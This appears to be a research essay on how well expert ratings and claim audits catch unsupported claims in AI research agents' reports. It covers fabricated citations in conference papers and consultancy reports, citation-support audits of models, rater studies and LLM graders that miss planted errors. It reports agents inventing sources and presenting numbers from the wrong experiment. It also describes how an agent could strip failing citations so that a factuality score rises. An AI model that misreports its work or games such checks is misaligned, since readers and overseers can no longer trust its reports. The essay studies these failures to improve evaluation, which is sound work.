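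Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by type. He judged that 66 were entirely invented and that 27 mixed real and false details. Four gave a working link or identifier that led to a different paper. These are harder to catch because a reviewer who clicks the link sees a real paper and may look no further. Ansari did the sorting alone and relied on GPTZero's notes, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

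GPTZero profits from alarm about false citations, and Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. But researchers with no product to sell have found the same problem elsewhere. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one nonexistent work, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 fabricated references after checking 464 suspicious ones by hand, but the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026 at the one conference with complete data for both years.

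NeurIPS and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) disagree about what a fabricated reference means for the rest of a paper. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that false references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For instance, an author might have given a language model a rough description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. In a statement on why it rejects papers with fabricated citations, ACL argues that a fabricated citation compromises the whole document, because a citation is a claim that two works are related.

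The board's explanation fits the two top-rated ICLR papers well. It fits some of the wholly invented NeurIPS references less easily, though a model could have garbled a real source beyond recognition. Neither GPTZero nor Ansari checked the sentences that the references were meant to support, so their results don't show that the papers' findings are false. They do show that a paper can get favourable reviews while citing sources that don't exist.

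### Consultancy reports

Reports by consulting firms are closer to what research agents write, and clients act on them. But the evidence that anyone thought them good is weaker, because a firm's decision to publish or a client's payment is not the same as an expert's rating.

In October 2025 KPMG published a report on how companies serve customers with "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. It included short case studies from many countries, with 45 citations. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, GPTZero tried to find each source and judged five citations accurate. Another 28 pointed to a real source but got the title, author or other details wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace.

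The investigators then asked whether the 33 traceable sources supported the case studies. Twelve did, seven did in part, and 14 did not. Setting these verdicts against the verdicts on the citations themselves gives an odd result. ("Unsure" is GPTZero's label for a citation with wrong details that might still be an honest mistake.)

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the case study | Partly | Does not |
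|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its case study, while six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones did. The numbers are small, but in this report an accurate reference did not indicate that the claim beside it was sound. A tool that only confirms that sources exist would have passed the four case studies that their accurate citations did not fully support, so someone has to compare each claim with its source.

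According to GPTZero's explanations, 11 of the 14 unsupported case studies failed because the source didn't describe AI agents, the report's subject. The "agents" at the Dutch telecoms company KPN were human staff. A claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. A claim that the Austrian electricity company Verbund used AI agents to run household appliances cited an announcement that Verbund's investment arm was funding a Swedish start-up.

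GPTZero's staff did not check every claim in their audit, and some of their verdicts are questionable. They rated one source as only partly supporting a claim because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but a source's quality doesn't determine whether it backs the claim. In another case, the footnote may only have been two paragraphs out of place. The organisations in the case studies provided better confirmation of errors, and these were errors of fact, not just of citation. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's descriptions of their AI use were wrong, and KPMG withdrew the report. How much of the report an AI system wrote remains unconfirmed, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes.

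In Canada, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with shortages of doctors and nurses, and published it in May 2025. Six months later, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or that nobody could find. The journalist's investigation gives no error rate because it doesn't include a count of the claims checked. But the reporter contacted researchers whom Deloitte had named as authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, said her team had never carried out the cost-effectiveness study attributed to it and never had the financial data to do so.

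Deloitte said it stood by its recommendations and that the corrections did not affect its findings (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). It said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations. The province's health department also defended the plan, telling Brake (2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*) that the plan's long-term value lay in a model for forecasting staffing needs, which the false citations did not affect.

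The forecasting model may well be sound, but the rest of Deloitte's defence is harder to accept. The plan cited one nonexistent paper for the claim that paying staff incentives costs less than recruiting and training replacements, and another for the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. A government deciding how to spend its health budget would want to know whether those claims are true. If removing the citations doesn't change the recommendations, the recommendations were never based on them, though anyone reading the plan would have assumed they were.

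Other firms have had similar trouble. Deloitte's Australian firm partly refunded the Australian government for a report that cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, describes a report on loyalty points that EY Canada recalled in May 2026, after one investigation put the share of hallucinated references at up to 60%. An auditor could catch another of its mistakes without opening any sources. The report's summary valued the whole market at over US$200 billion, with 30–50% of points unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at over US$200 billion.

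### How often research agents' citations fail

Somebody chose to expose each of the cases so far, so they can't show how common such failures are. Systematic audits of research agents give a better idea. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues tested public search and research tools from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity. They used a language model as judge, after confirming that it agreed with human raters. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The deep-research versions were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, and some cited sources very thoroughly, but large fractions of their statements still had no support in the sources they listed.

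A more recent audit separates what a reader can easily check from what takes work. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 language models work as research agents on questions drawn from a set of 130. For every pair of a claim and a citation, they tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. They call the last test a "fact check", although it measures support and not truth. Five of the models show the pattern:

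| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's citations link to live pages about the right subject, but fewer than half of those pages were judged to support the sentence that cited them. A reader who only clicked a few links to see whether they worked and were on topic could trust the report more than it deserves.

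Longer research reduced the share of claims that were supported. Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links and relevance held steady. They attribute the drop to models mixing up facts when they have to combine too many pages. Longer research may also have led to more specific claims, which are harder to support. In either case, a reader who takes a long trail of searches as a sign of rigour could be badly misled.

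These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. The judge gave a claim zero if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left it uncertain, so a slightly misplaced citation counted the same as a false statement. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The relevance judge saw at most 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact-check judge worked from the same shortened text, it would have missed anything further down. Even so, Fan and colleagues, using a different method, also found that more than a quarter of the claim-source pairs from OpenAI's agent lacked full support.

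None of the 14 models is among the newest, and newer agents may cite more accurately. But the experiment with search limits is a reason not to assume that agents will cite better just because they search more.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Some agents run their own experiments and write up the results, which adds a kind of error that is especially hard to see. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a public benchmark in which nine agents each tackled fifteen open research problems. A language model had audited the integrity of all 135 papers, and only 21 passed. Commentators often describe such failures as made-up data.

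Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand, comparing each number with the agent's saved files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might train a model ten times and report the accuracy from the seventh run as the result of the third. Such a number is precise and plausible, so a specialist who read only the paper would have little reason to doubt it.

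Simple automated checks also miss most misattributed numbers. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept 87–95% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests whether the words around the number identify the right experiment. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified to the correct source. However, this stricter test meant that the checker certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined.

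### Whether unsupported claims do any harm

Defenders of overall ratings can reply that many unsupported claims are true, or false in ways that don't matter, so an audit can make a useful report look much worse than it is. The audits provide good evidence for this. Annotators could trace 57% of the claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker failed to certify to a proper source in one sample, and 72% in another. Six of KPMG's "hallucinated" citations led to sources that backed the text. One of the untraceable papers that Deloitte cited was meant to show that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress, which hardly anyone would dispute.

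The reply is right about raw failure rates, since a model's 48% score on support does not mean that 52% of its statements are false. It also explains how Kosmos's collaborators could be so enthusiastic about a system that gets a fifth of its statements wrong.

The fact that some failed claims are harmless is a weak reason to skip the audit, because a reader looking at a list of claims can't tell the harmless failures from the serious ones. The claim about respiratory therapists and the claim about staff incentives appeared in the same plan, with citations in the same style, and the second was exposed only when a reporter emailed the supposed authors. Some errors also concerned central points. Kosmos was least accurate in its interpretations, and most of KPMG's unsupported case studies failed on the report's main subject.

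Even a true claim is less useful when its citation doesn't lead to a source that supports it. A doctor who wants to know how large the study was, or whether it included patients like hers, needs that source. Without it, she has nothing to show a colleague who challenges the claim, and no way of knowing that the claim is true.

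## Whether experts notice wrong claims when they rate a report

Overall ratings would already reflect much of what an audit measures if experts marked a report down whenever it made false or badly sourced claims. But if experts mostly miss such claims, readers can't rely much on a high rating to rule them out.

Ratings and audits can be weakly correlated because raters miss errors or because they notice them but decide they don't matter. The correlation alone doesn't show which. Most studies with human raters measure whether sources support a report's claims rather than whether the claims are true, so they mainly show how raters respond to bad sourcing.

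### Crowd workers in 2023 and website users in 2025

In an early study with a discouraging result, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) studied four search engines that write answers with citations instead of listing links. They put 1,450 questions to each engine and hired 34 crowd workers to assess the answers. Workers rated each answer's fluency and helpfulness on five-point scales before comparing its sentences with the cited pages. Each answer took about four minutes to assess in total.

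| Engine | Perceived helpfulness (out of 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |

Helpfulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues concluded that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the correlation is based on the four engine averages in the table, so it doesn't show whether the better-cited answers from any one engine seemed less helpful. With four points, chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in 25. The helpfulness averages also differ by less than a third of a point. The pattern was different for citation recall. Helpfulness rose with recall among three of the engines, but the fourth, YouChat, came first on helpfulness even though it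 rarely backed up its sentences with citations.

Liu and colleagues' explanation doesn't require the workers to have been fooled. Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources' wording, which makes accurate citation easy but can produce an answer to a different question. When the team asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The cited pages supported those statements, but the statements were irrelevant to the question, so a worker who gave the answer a low rating was right.

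*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about citations. On the team's website, people put their own questions to two unnamed AI models with web search and voted for the better answer. The site collected 12,652 votes from users around the world between March and May 2025. The team then added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model to see which were associated with winning. Longer answers won more often (coefficient 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209).

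For about 800 of the conversations, a language model read the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so a one-unit lead in either kind on the study's normalised scale would give an otherwise equal answer about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If users had been checking sources, supporting citations should have helped much more than irrelevant ones.

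Longer answers tend to contain more citations of every kind, so both correlations may partly reflect voters' preference for longer answers. For some of the citations labeled "irrelevant", the claim differed only slightly from the cited page. The voters were members of the public reading answers of a few hundred words. Three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons and agreed with the voters in 68% of cases, excluding ties, so expert votes on these answers would have been similar but far from identical.

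### Experts in the ScholarQA-CS2 study

ScholarQA-CS2, developed at the Allen Institute for AI, tests research agents on computer-science questions. A language model scores each report on coverage, relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation precision and citation recall, and the final score is the average of the four. Hwang and colleagues examined how well these scores match experts' preferences, and their study is the most informative one on whether experts respond to sourcing.

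Five experts from the freelance platform Upwork, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, judged the reports. For each of 200 questions, experts ranked three reports from a pool of six systems, which gave 600 pairs of reports. Two experts judged each pair, and they agreed on only 55.0% of the pairs, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. Because the experts disagreed this often, no automatic score could closely match all their preferences.

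In two smaller rounds, experts first assessed each report's relevance, coverage and citations, which included checking five to eight central claims, and then ranked the reports. One round had 60 pairs on questions in or near each expert's field, and the other had 75 pairs on questions the experts wrote about topics they knew intimately. The table gives Kendall's tau between each automatic score and the experts' overall preferences. The first column shows ranges because six models were used as judges.

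| Automatic score | 600 pairs, ranking only | 60 pairs near the expert's field, after checking | 75 pairs on the expert's own questions, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 0.19 to 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Citation recall | 0.15 to 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Relevance | −0.14 to 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The correlations between citation scores and expert preferences are weak but consistently positive. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.25 means that the experts preferred the better-cited report in about five pairs out of eight. Citation scores also predicted preferences better than coverage or relevance scores did. In the main study, the citation-precision score matched an expert's choice of winner (or tie) in 42.3% of all pairs and 59.0% of the pairs on which the experts agreed with each other. The coverage score matched the experts' choice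 in 54.3% of the pairs on which they agreed. Hwang and colleagues take results like these to mean that experts pay attention to citations even when making a broad judgment.

That may be right, but an agent that cites well may also write well, so experts who never looked at a citation would tend to prefer its reports anyway. The institute's own ScholarQA system ranked first with both the experts and the automatic score, which alone would produce some positive correlation.

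Experts' ratings of citation recall and coverage agreed with the automatic scores more closely than their overall preferences did. In the round on questions near their own fields, the automatic score for citation recall had a tau of 0.31 with experts' overall preferences and 0.59 with their ratings of citation recall. On their own questions, the figures were 0.29 and 0.43. The gap was largest for coverage in the first of these rounds, where tau was 0.00 for preferences and 0.49 for coverage ratings. So experts could recognize these qualities when asked about them, but gave them limited weight when choosing a winner. However, asking directly about citation precision made little difference.

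Experts' preferences agreed less with the audit when their expertise was deeper. From the round near their fields to the round on their own questions, tau between preference and the overall automatic score fell from 0.50 to 0.25, and tau for citation precision fell from 0.38 to 0.22. The second round also left out Elicit, the system on which experts and automatic scores had disagreed most, which should have made agreement easier. Specialists may judge a claim by what they already know and care less about whether the reference beside it is adequate. They may also expect more from a source, as Hwang and colleagues suggest, because their own ratings of citation recall moved away from the model's too. Each round had fewer than 80 pairs, so part of the drop could be chance.

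The experts also differed in what they rewarded. One, with the pseudonym WoolyCat, put much more weight on citation recall and relevance, while FancyFox's preferences correlated mainly with relevance and coverage. For a third, GrandTiger, the usual positive link between citation scores and preference didn't hold. A general statement that experts notice or ignore bad sourcing is therefore an average over people who judge reports quite differently.

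### Why experts ranked Elicit fifth

Elicit's reports come closest to a documented case of well-sourced work that experts rated poorly. Elicit ranked second of the six systems on the automatic score but fifth in the experts' ratings. Four pairs of systems appear in opposite order in the two rankings, and three of those pairs include Elicit. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation between the two rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

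The automatic score averages relevance and coverage with the two citation measures, so Elicit may have ranked second without having the second-best sourcing. Hwang and colleagues also converted all the reports to a single format to hide which system wrote them, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse than its designers intended.

The experts may also have been right about Elicit and the model wrong. In a follow-up study, 15 researchers checked individual claims against the evidence quoted in the reports and often found Elicit's claims confusing. When Hwang and colleagues left those claims out, agreement between the researchers and the model on whether a claim had full support rose from 69% to 75%. Confusing claims are a real fault for readers, and a model's "supported" verdict on them is less reliable. The experts may have been reacting to unclear writing, to the reformatting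 or to poor support that the model overlooked. These explanations would have quite different implications for whether experts can be trusted.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results point in opposite directions

The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that raters ignored citations in 2023 and had learned to value them by 2026. In 2023, crowd workers spent four minutes on a short answer and rated it before opening any sources. The later study used people with research training, who spent far longer on full reports. The −0.96 is calculated from averages for four engines, while the taus of 0.15 to 0.38 are calculated from individual reports.

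The systems changed too. Bing Chat achieved high citation precision largely by copying, so in that sample good citations came with stilted or irrelevant answers. A research agent that draws on dozens of sources and writes its own synthesis doesn't face quite the same trade-off, but the trade-off hasn't disappeared. The DM-Lab system at TREC 2026, which built its reports claim by claim, also had precise citations and low ratings. How a system uses its sources probably explains more of the change in sign than any change in raters does.

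### Impressions of factuality in the Wyvern study

In *Wyvern*, Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) asked raters directly about facts. The system, also called Wyvern, writes technical reports. Before finishing a report, it splits the draft into claims, compares each with the sources cited in the same paragraph, and rewrites or deletes those that fail this check. This step raised its citation recall from 60.9% to 73.8%.

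The researchers asked 27 volunteers from computing research to choose a topic, then gave each volunteer one report by Wyvern and one by a rival system without saying which was which. They asked, among other things, which report had "better factuality to the best of your knowledge". Of the 27 questionnaires, 23 came back complete. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rival system | Raters who found Wyvern more factual | Raters who found Wyvern more useful | Rival's citation recall |
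|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 52.3% |
| WikiAutoGen | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 31.5% |
| WebThinker | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | Has no citations |

In total, 20 of the 23 raters thought the Wyvern report was more factual, which is consistent with the measurements, where more of Wyvern's claims were supported. A finer comparison isn't possible, because the ratings for STORM and WikiAutoGen differ by only one person. The two columns also cover different qualities, since the raters were asked about facts and a language model measured citation recall.

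The raters gave Wyvern's factuality an average of 4.22 out of 5, although citations didn't support about a quarter of its claims. Most of the unsupported claims seem to have been in paragraphs without any citations, and 94.6% of the claims with citations were supported. An uncited claim can still be true, and the raters may have known that many of these were, so the high rating doesn't necessarily show overconfidence.

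Motetti and colleagues also found one clearly false statement while reviewing the weaknesses of Wyvern's reports. The cited source contained the same mistake, so checking the citation would not have revealed it. Wyvern's own checking step had missed it too. Only someone who knew the subject or looked beyond the cited source could have caught it.

### Errors planted on purpose

In the studies above, the better-sourced report may have been better in other ways too. A planted-error test avoids this problem by comparing a sound report with a version of it that has a known fault. If the rating stays the same, the rater either missed the fault or thought it unimportant. The planted-error tests below all used language models as raters, so they are only indirect evidence about human experts.

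In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested RACE, an existing quality score for which a language model marks a report against criteria written for each question. They chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each question they generated three reports, with information up to December 2025, January 2025 and January 2024. RACE's mark for comprehensiveness was 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for those almost a year out of date. Its mark for insight fell only from 50.54 to 48.78.

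The criteria explain why. One is whether the report identifies the law behind the potential ban, which a report from a year earlier could do just as well. Ben Avraham and colleagues built an alternative in which an agent searches for current information and then writes questions such as whether the report gives the deadline as 23 January 2026. Scores on that measure fell from 79.35 to 44.80 for the January 2025 reports and to 22.34 for the January 2024 ones. A drop was to be expected because the questions contain facts that the older reports lacked. The RACE result is more useful because it shows how a grader with sensible criteria but no knowledge of recent events can approve an obsolete report.

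In a second test, the team generated two equally fluent reports for each of 10 complex questions, one sound and one with circular arguments or unsupported claims. The flawed reports scored about 9% lower on RACE on average, and several scored higher than their sound versions. On the team's own measure, which uses an agent to look up evidence and test the reasoning against it, the flawed reports scored about 40% lower.

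No people rated these reports, so the result may not hold for human raters. Ben Avraham and colleagues describe RACE as a validated stand-in for human preference, but a score can match human preferences on ordinary reports and still respond differently to unusual faults. A lawyer who had followed the TikTok case would notice at once that the joint venture was missing, while a general reader given only the criteria might do no better than RACE.

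*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) covers a larger set of faults. Alexander took one finished project, a short paper and its code, and made seven copies with a different error in each. Seven language models then marked every copy three times against a 26-item rubric. The models also saw a record of what happened when the code ran. The table shows the average mark and the marks from one strict grader and one lenient one.

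| Version of the project | All seven graders | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95 | 92 | 100 |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjustment described in the paper but missing from the model | 90 | 77 | 97 |
| Wrong headline result | 92 | 87 | 100 |
| Tests that test nothing | 92 | 88 | 98 |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93 | 90 | 100 |
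| Paper claims to estimate a causal effect but the model doesn't | 93 | 86 | 100 |
| Reference to a table that doesn't exist | 95 | 93 | 100 |

Only the invented data had a large effect, because the rubric gives zero to any project whose main paper uses simulated data and six of the seven graders applied that rule. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the project 100. A wrong headline result lowered the score by three points on average, even though a headline result is about as central as a claim can be.

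A small deduction doesn't prove that a grader missed the error. Unless an error triggers a rule that gives zero overall, it can lower the mark only on the items it affects, so a grader could spot the wrong headline, say so in a comment and still award more than 90%. GPT-6 Sol seems to have noticed several faults, because it took off 15 points for the missing adjustment and 5 for the wrong headline, and its repeated marks for one project usually differ by only about 2. Gemini 3.8 Flash took nothing off for the headline, and we would need its comments to tell whether it noticed the error. The test also used a single project, and some of the errors were in the code, which the reader of a research report never sees.

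Alexander includes one comparison with human markers, on 56 real student projects. All seven models gave lower marks on average than teaching assistants had, by between 6 and 48 points out of 100, and each model's marks correlated with the assistants' at between 0.46 and 0.74. This gives little reason to think the assistants would have been stricter than the models about planted errors. But they never saw the altered copies, and a lenient marker may still react strongly to a false headline.

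Language models do much better when their task is to find errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had AI reviewers write reports on them. The best system in each field caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Some models caught more errors when given detailed instructions on what to check instead of a one-sentence request for a referee's report. In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 36.7% to 53.3%, but GPT-5.5 only from 60.5% to 61.3%.

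This contrast suggests that a rater who is able to find an error can still give a rating that doesn't reflect it. The size of the gap is unknown because the two sets of tests used different models, papers and errors. In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, experts' answers about coverage and citation recall followed the automatic scores more closely than their rankings did, which is some human evidence for the same idea.

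### Checking time

The simplest reason a rater might miss a bad citation is lack of time. The ranking task in the ScholarQA-CS2 study gave experts about 15 minutes per report, and reading takes up most of that. The tasks on relevance, coverage and citations added some 40 to 45 minutes for three reports. With 15 to 24 claims to check, experts had at most three minutes per claim. They could work this quickly because they checked claims against the evidence each report supplied and didn't have to search the sources themselves.

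After this checking, the links between citation scores and preference were somewhat stronger, at 0.22 to 0.38 compared with 0.15 to 0.26 without it. This would be expected if lack of time were the obstacle, but the questions and the match between expert and topic had also changed, and the two ranges overlap. Other evidence is also mixed. The TREC assessors' preference between the two RMIT runs reversed in the batch where they first listed the required facts, but Wu and colleagues found that claim checking did not change agreement with human preferences.

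Extra time helps raters notice wrong claims only if they spend it on the sources. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, citation errors were the hardest kind to find. The AI reviewer that always retrieved and read the cited papers caught 46.7% of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, three systems that weren't required to retrieve anything caught 58% to 60%, apparently by using knowledge of the literature already stored in the models. If people are similar, a specialist who knows the cited work may spot a misquotation from memory, but other raters would have to open the paper.

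### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency for a good general impression to raise a person's ratings of specific qualities they haven't examined separately. A rater who finds a report clear and well organised may assume it is accurate.

Some of the results are consistent with a halo effect but don't prove one. The 2023 crowd workers' ratings put the four search engines in the same order for fluency and for helpfulness. In the comparison between Wyvern and STORM, raters unanimously preferred Wyvern on structure, clarity, engagement and factuality. But fluent answers can actually be more helpful, and Wyvern may have been better than STORM on every criterion.

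The comparison between Wyvern and WebThinker counts against a strong halo effect. Five of the eight raters thought WebThinker's report had the more logical structure, and five found it more engaging, yet six called Wyvern's more factual. At least one rater must have judged factuality separately from structure. The ScholarQA-CS2 experts also separated qualities when asked to. Their coverage ratings followed the automatic score much more closely than their overall preferences did, which could not have happened if the ratings merely echoed those preferences. The halo effect could still be strong when raters give only one overall judgment and aren't asked about accuracy separately.

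### Length and the number of citations

Readers can prefer a longer answer for bad reasons, because it looks thorough and gives them more to verify. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, length was more strongly associated with winning than the number of citations was. The effect was less than half as large for simple factual questions (0.156 compared with 0.334), which suggests that users wanted length mainly where there was more to say. Even answers to requests for analysis were typically under 400 words, so the preference for length may disappear or reverse for reports of several thousand words. A few of Wyvern's raters complained about excessive length and repetition, and the TREC assessors showed no clear preference for longer reports.

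The number of citations is harder to rule out as an influence. Arena, the platform that hosts Search Arena, suggests that references make an answer feel credible even to users who don't click on them. The published votes don't record clicks, so this is an interpretation, but it would explain why irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones. The raters who judged Wyvern's reports more factual than WebThinker's, which had no citations, may have reacted the same way, or they may equally have recognised more errors in WebThinker's text. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing different experts the same report with all its references, half of them, or irrelevant ones in their place, and asking each expert how accurate it seems.

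## How far claim audits can be trusted

When a report that experts liked does badly in a claim audit, either the experts missed something or the audit is wrong. Audits can go wrong at every step, from choosing what to check to giving a verdict. Some of these errors make a report look worse than it is and others make it look better, and readers can't tell from the final percentage which kind it contains.

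### Which sentences become claims

Checkable statements are hard to separate from opinions. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues left opinions out of their audit but kept a sentence that called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" for scheduling construction work in unpredictable conditions. An expert looked through recent surveys, found no agreement and marked the sentence inconclusive, so it counted against the report. An auditor who read it as an opinion would have skipped it, and the report would have scored slightly higher.

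Claim audits sometimes give verdicts on sentences that no evidence could settle, and these verdicts change the score without measuring accuracy. ExpertQA is an older set of AI answers in which specialists graded each sentence for accuracy. When Huang and colleagues ran their own checking agent on 200 of those sentences, it disagreed with the specialists on 90. Fourteen of the 90 weren't factual claims, including one that suggested the user narrow the question by time, place or source.

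Checkers also miss claims. For *DEER*, Han and colleagues had people mark every claim in two reports. The people found an average of 7.2 claims per paragraph, while GPT-5 mini, the language model that extracts claims in their system, found 5.2. The model's claims still covered about 91% of those the people marked, presumably because it often merged several into one. The other 9% go unchecked, which can help or hurt the report depending on how sound those claims are.

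### What a claim loses when it stands alone

Splitting a text into separate claims can remove the words that made a claim true. Factcheck-Bench, another set of human-checked AI answers, includes the claim that Lawson was first established in 1975. That is right for Lawson, Inc., the Japanese company, but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939. Factcheck-Bench marked the claim true and the *DeepFact* agent marked it false, and either verdict is defensible without the claim's context.

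Checking whole sentences, as Huang and colleagues do, avoids some of this. A report looks worse when one wrong detail fails a whole sentence, but it can also look better, because a checker may miss a small false detail in a long one, as their own agent sometimes did.

Splitting can also lose the relation between facts, as MontageLie showed with reordered stories. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in FactScore, the fact-by-fact method that did little better than guessing on MontageLie. The paper compared seven ways of having a language model write short summaries of clinical-trial results. One summary, of a trial on how the body processes a drug, reported a rise in a measurement that had fallen. FactScore gave it a perfect 1.00 because it reused the source's numbers. Another summary correctly reported a rise from 2.77 to 5.76, but conveyed it through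 the two numbers instead of in words that matched the source, and FactScore gave it 0.00.

Those two cases are hand-picked, but the averages raise the same doubt. The team's own method had the lowest average FactScore, 0.552, yet human readers found no reversed findings in its 120 summaries. The other six methods averaged between 0.770 and 0.856, and each reversed between 6 and 17 findings. The team's method had an advantage, because it received the direction of each finding as a fixed input before writing. FactScore was also of some use among the other six, since the two methods with the lowest scores reversed the most findings. Research reports are much longer than these summaries, so the failure rates may not carry over, but reports also make many claims about what rose or fell.

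### Claims without a citation

Han and colleagues' six claim types make it easier to see what an audit misses when it checks only sentences with a citation marker.

| Type | Description | Checked against a source? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section or paragraph | Yes |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section or paragraph | Yes |
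| D | Restates or summarises the report's own content | No |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge | No |
| F | Needs outside evidence, but the report gives no source | No |

In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims in types A to C had their own citation. A citation-only audit would skip more than a third of these checkable claims.

Han and colleagues estimate that using a language model to trace uncited claims back to earlier citations extends the audit to about 91% of the checkable claims. In a test on 131 uncited claims, about 71% of the citations the model picked were right, and it found about 74% of the right ones. Collecting every citation in a wide stretch of text around the claim found 93% of the right ones, but only 56% of the citations collected were right.

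Errors in tracing claims to their sources mostly make a report look worse than it is. If the model picks the wrong source, the checker will usually find no support there and fail the claim, even though the right source is in the report.

Type F causes the opposite error. These claims have no source to check, so *DEER* leaves them out of its factuality score, which is the share of claims in types A to C that sources support. Suppose a report has 100 claims of types A to C and sources support 80 of them, for a score of 80%. If the agent deleted the citations from the other 20, as the DM-Lab system did with its bad references, and left no source that the checker could trace, those claims would move to type F and the score would rise to 100%. The factuality score alone wouldn't reveal the change, but Han and colleagues also measure the share of all claims that fall in types A to C, which would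 drop.

The boundary between types E and F matters too, because it separates harmless common knowledge from assertions that may be invented. The model does not sort claims very reliably. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 67.5 across the six types and 79 when it only had to separate types A to C from the others. Some audits skip the sorting and count every uncited claim as a failure, as citation recall does. Unless they first remove common knowledge, a report loses points for leaving basic facts uncited, such as facts about photosynthesis.

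### Sources the checker can't open

Some cited pages have disappeared, and others are behind a paywall or CAPTCHA. To test their checker, Han and colleagues had two people compare 100 claims with the cited sources. The pair marked 82 as supported and 5 as not supported. The instructions had only one other label, for pages the checker could not open or process, which leaves 13 claims in that category.

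*DEER*'s formula counts those 13 claims as failures, which would give a score of 82%. Leaving them out gives 82 out of 87, or 94%. Neither figure is quite right, because some of the 13 may have support and others may not. Counting them as failures could be unfair to reports that cite subscription journals, but leaving them out could reward reports with dead or invented links.

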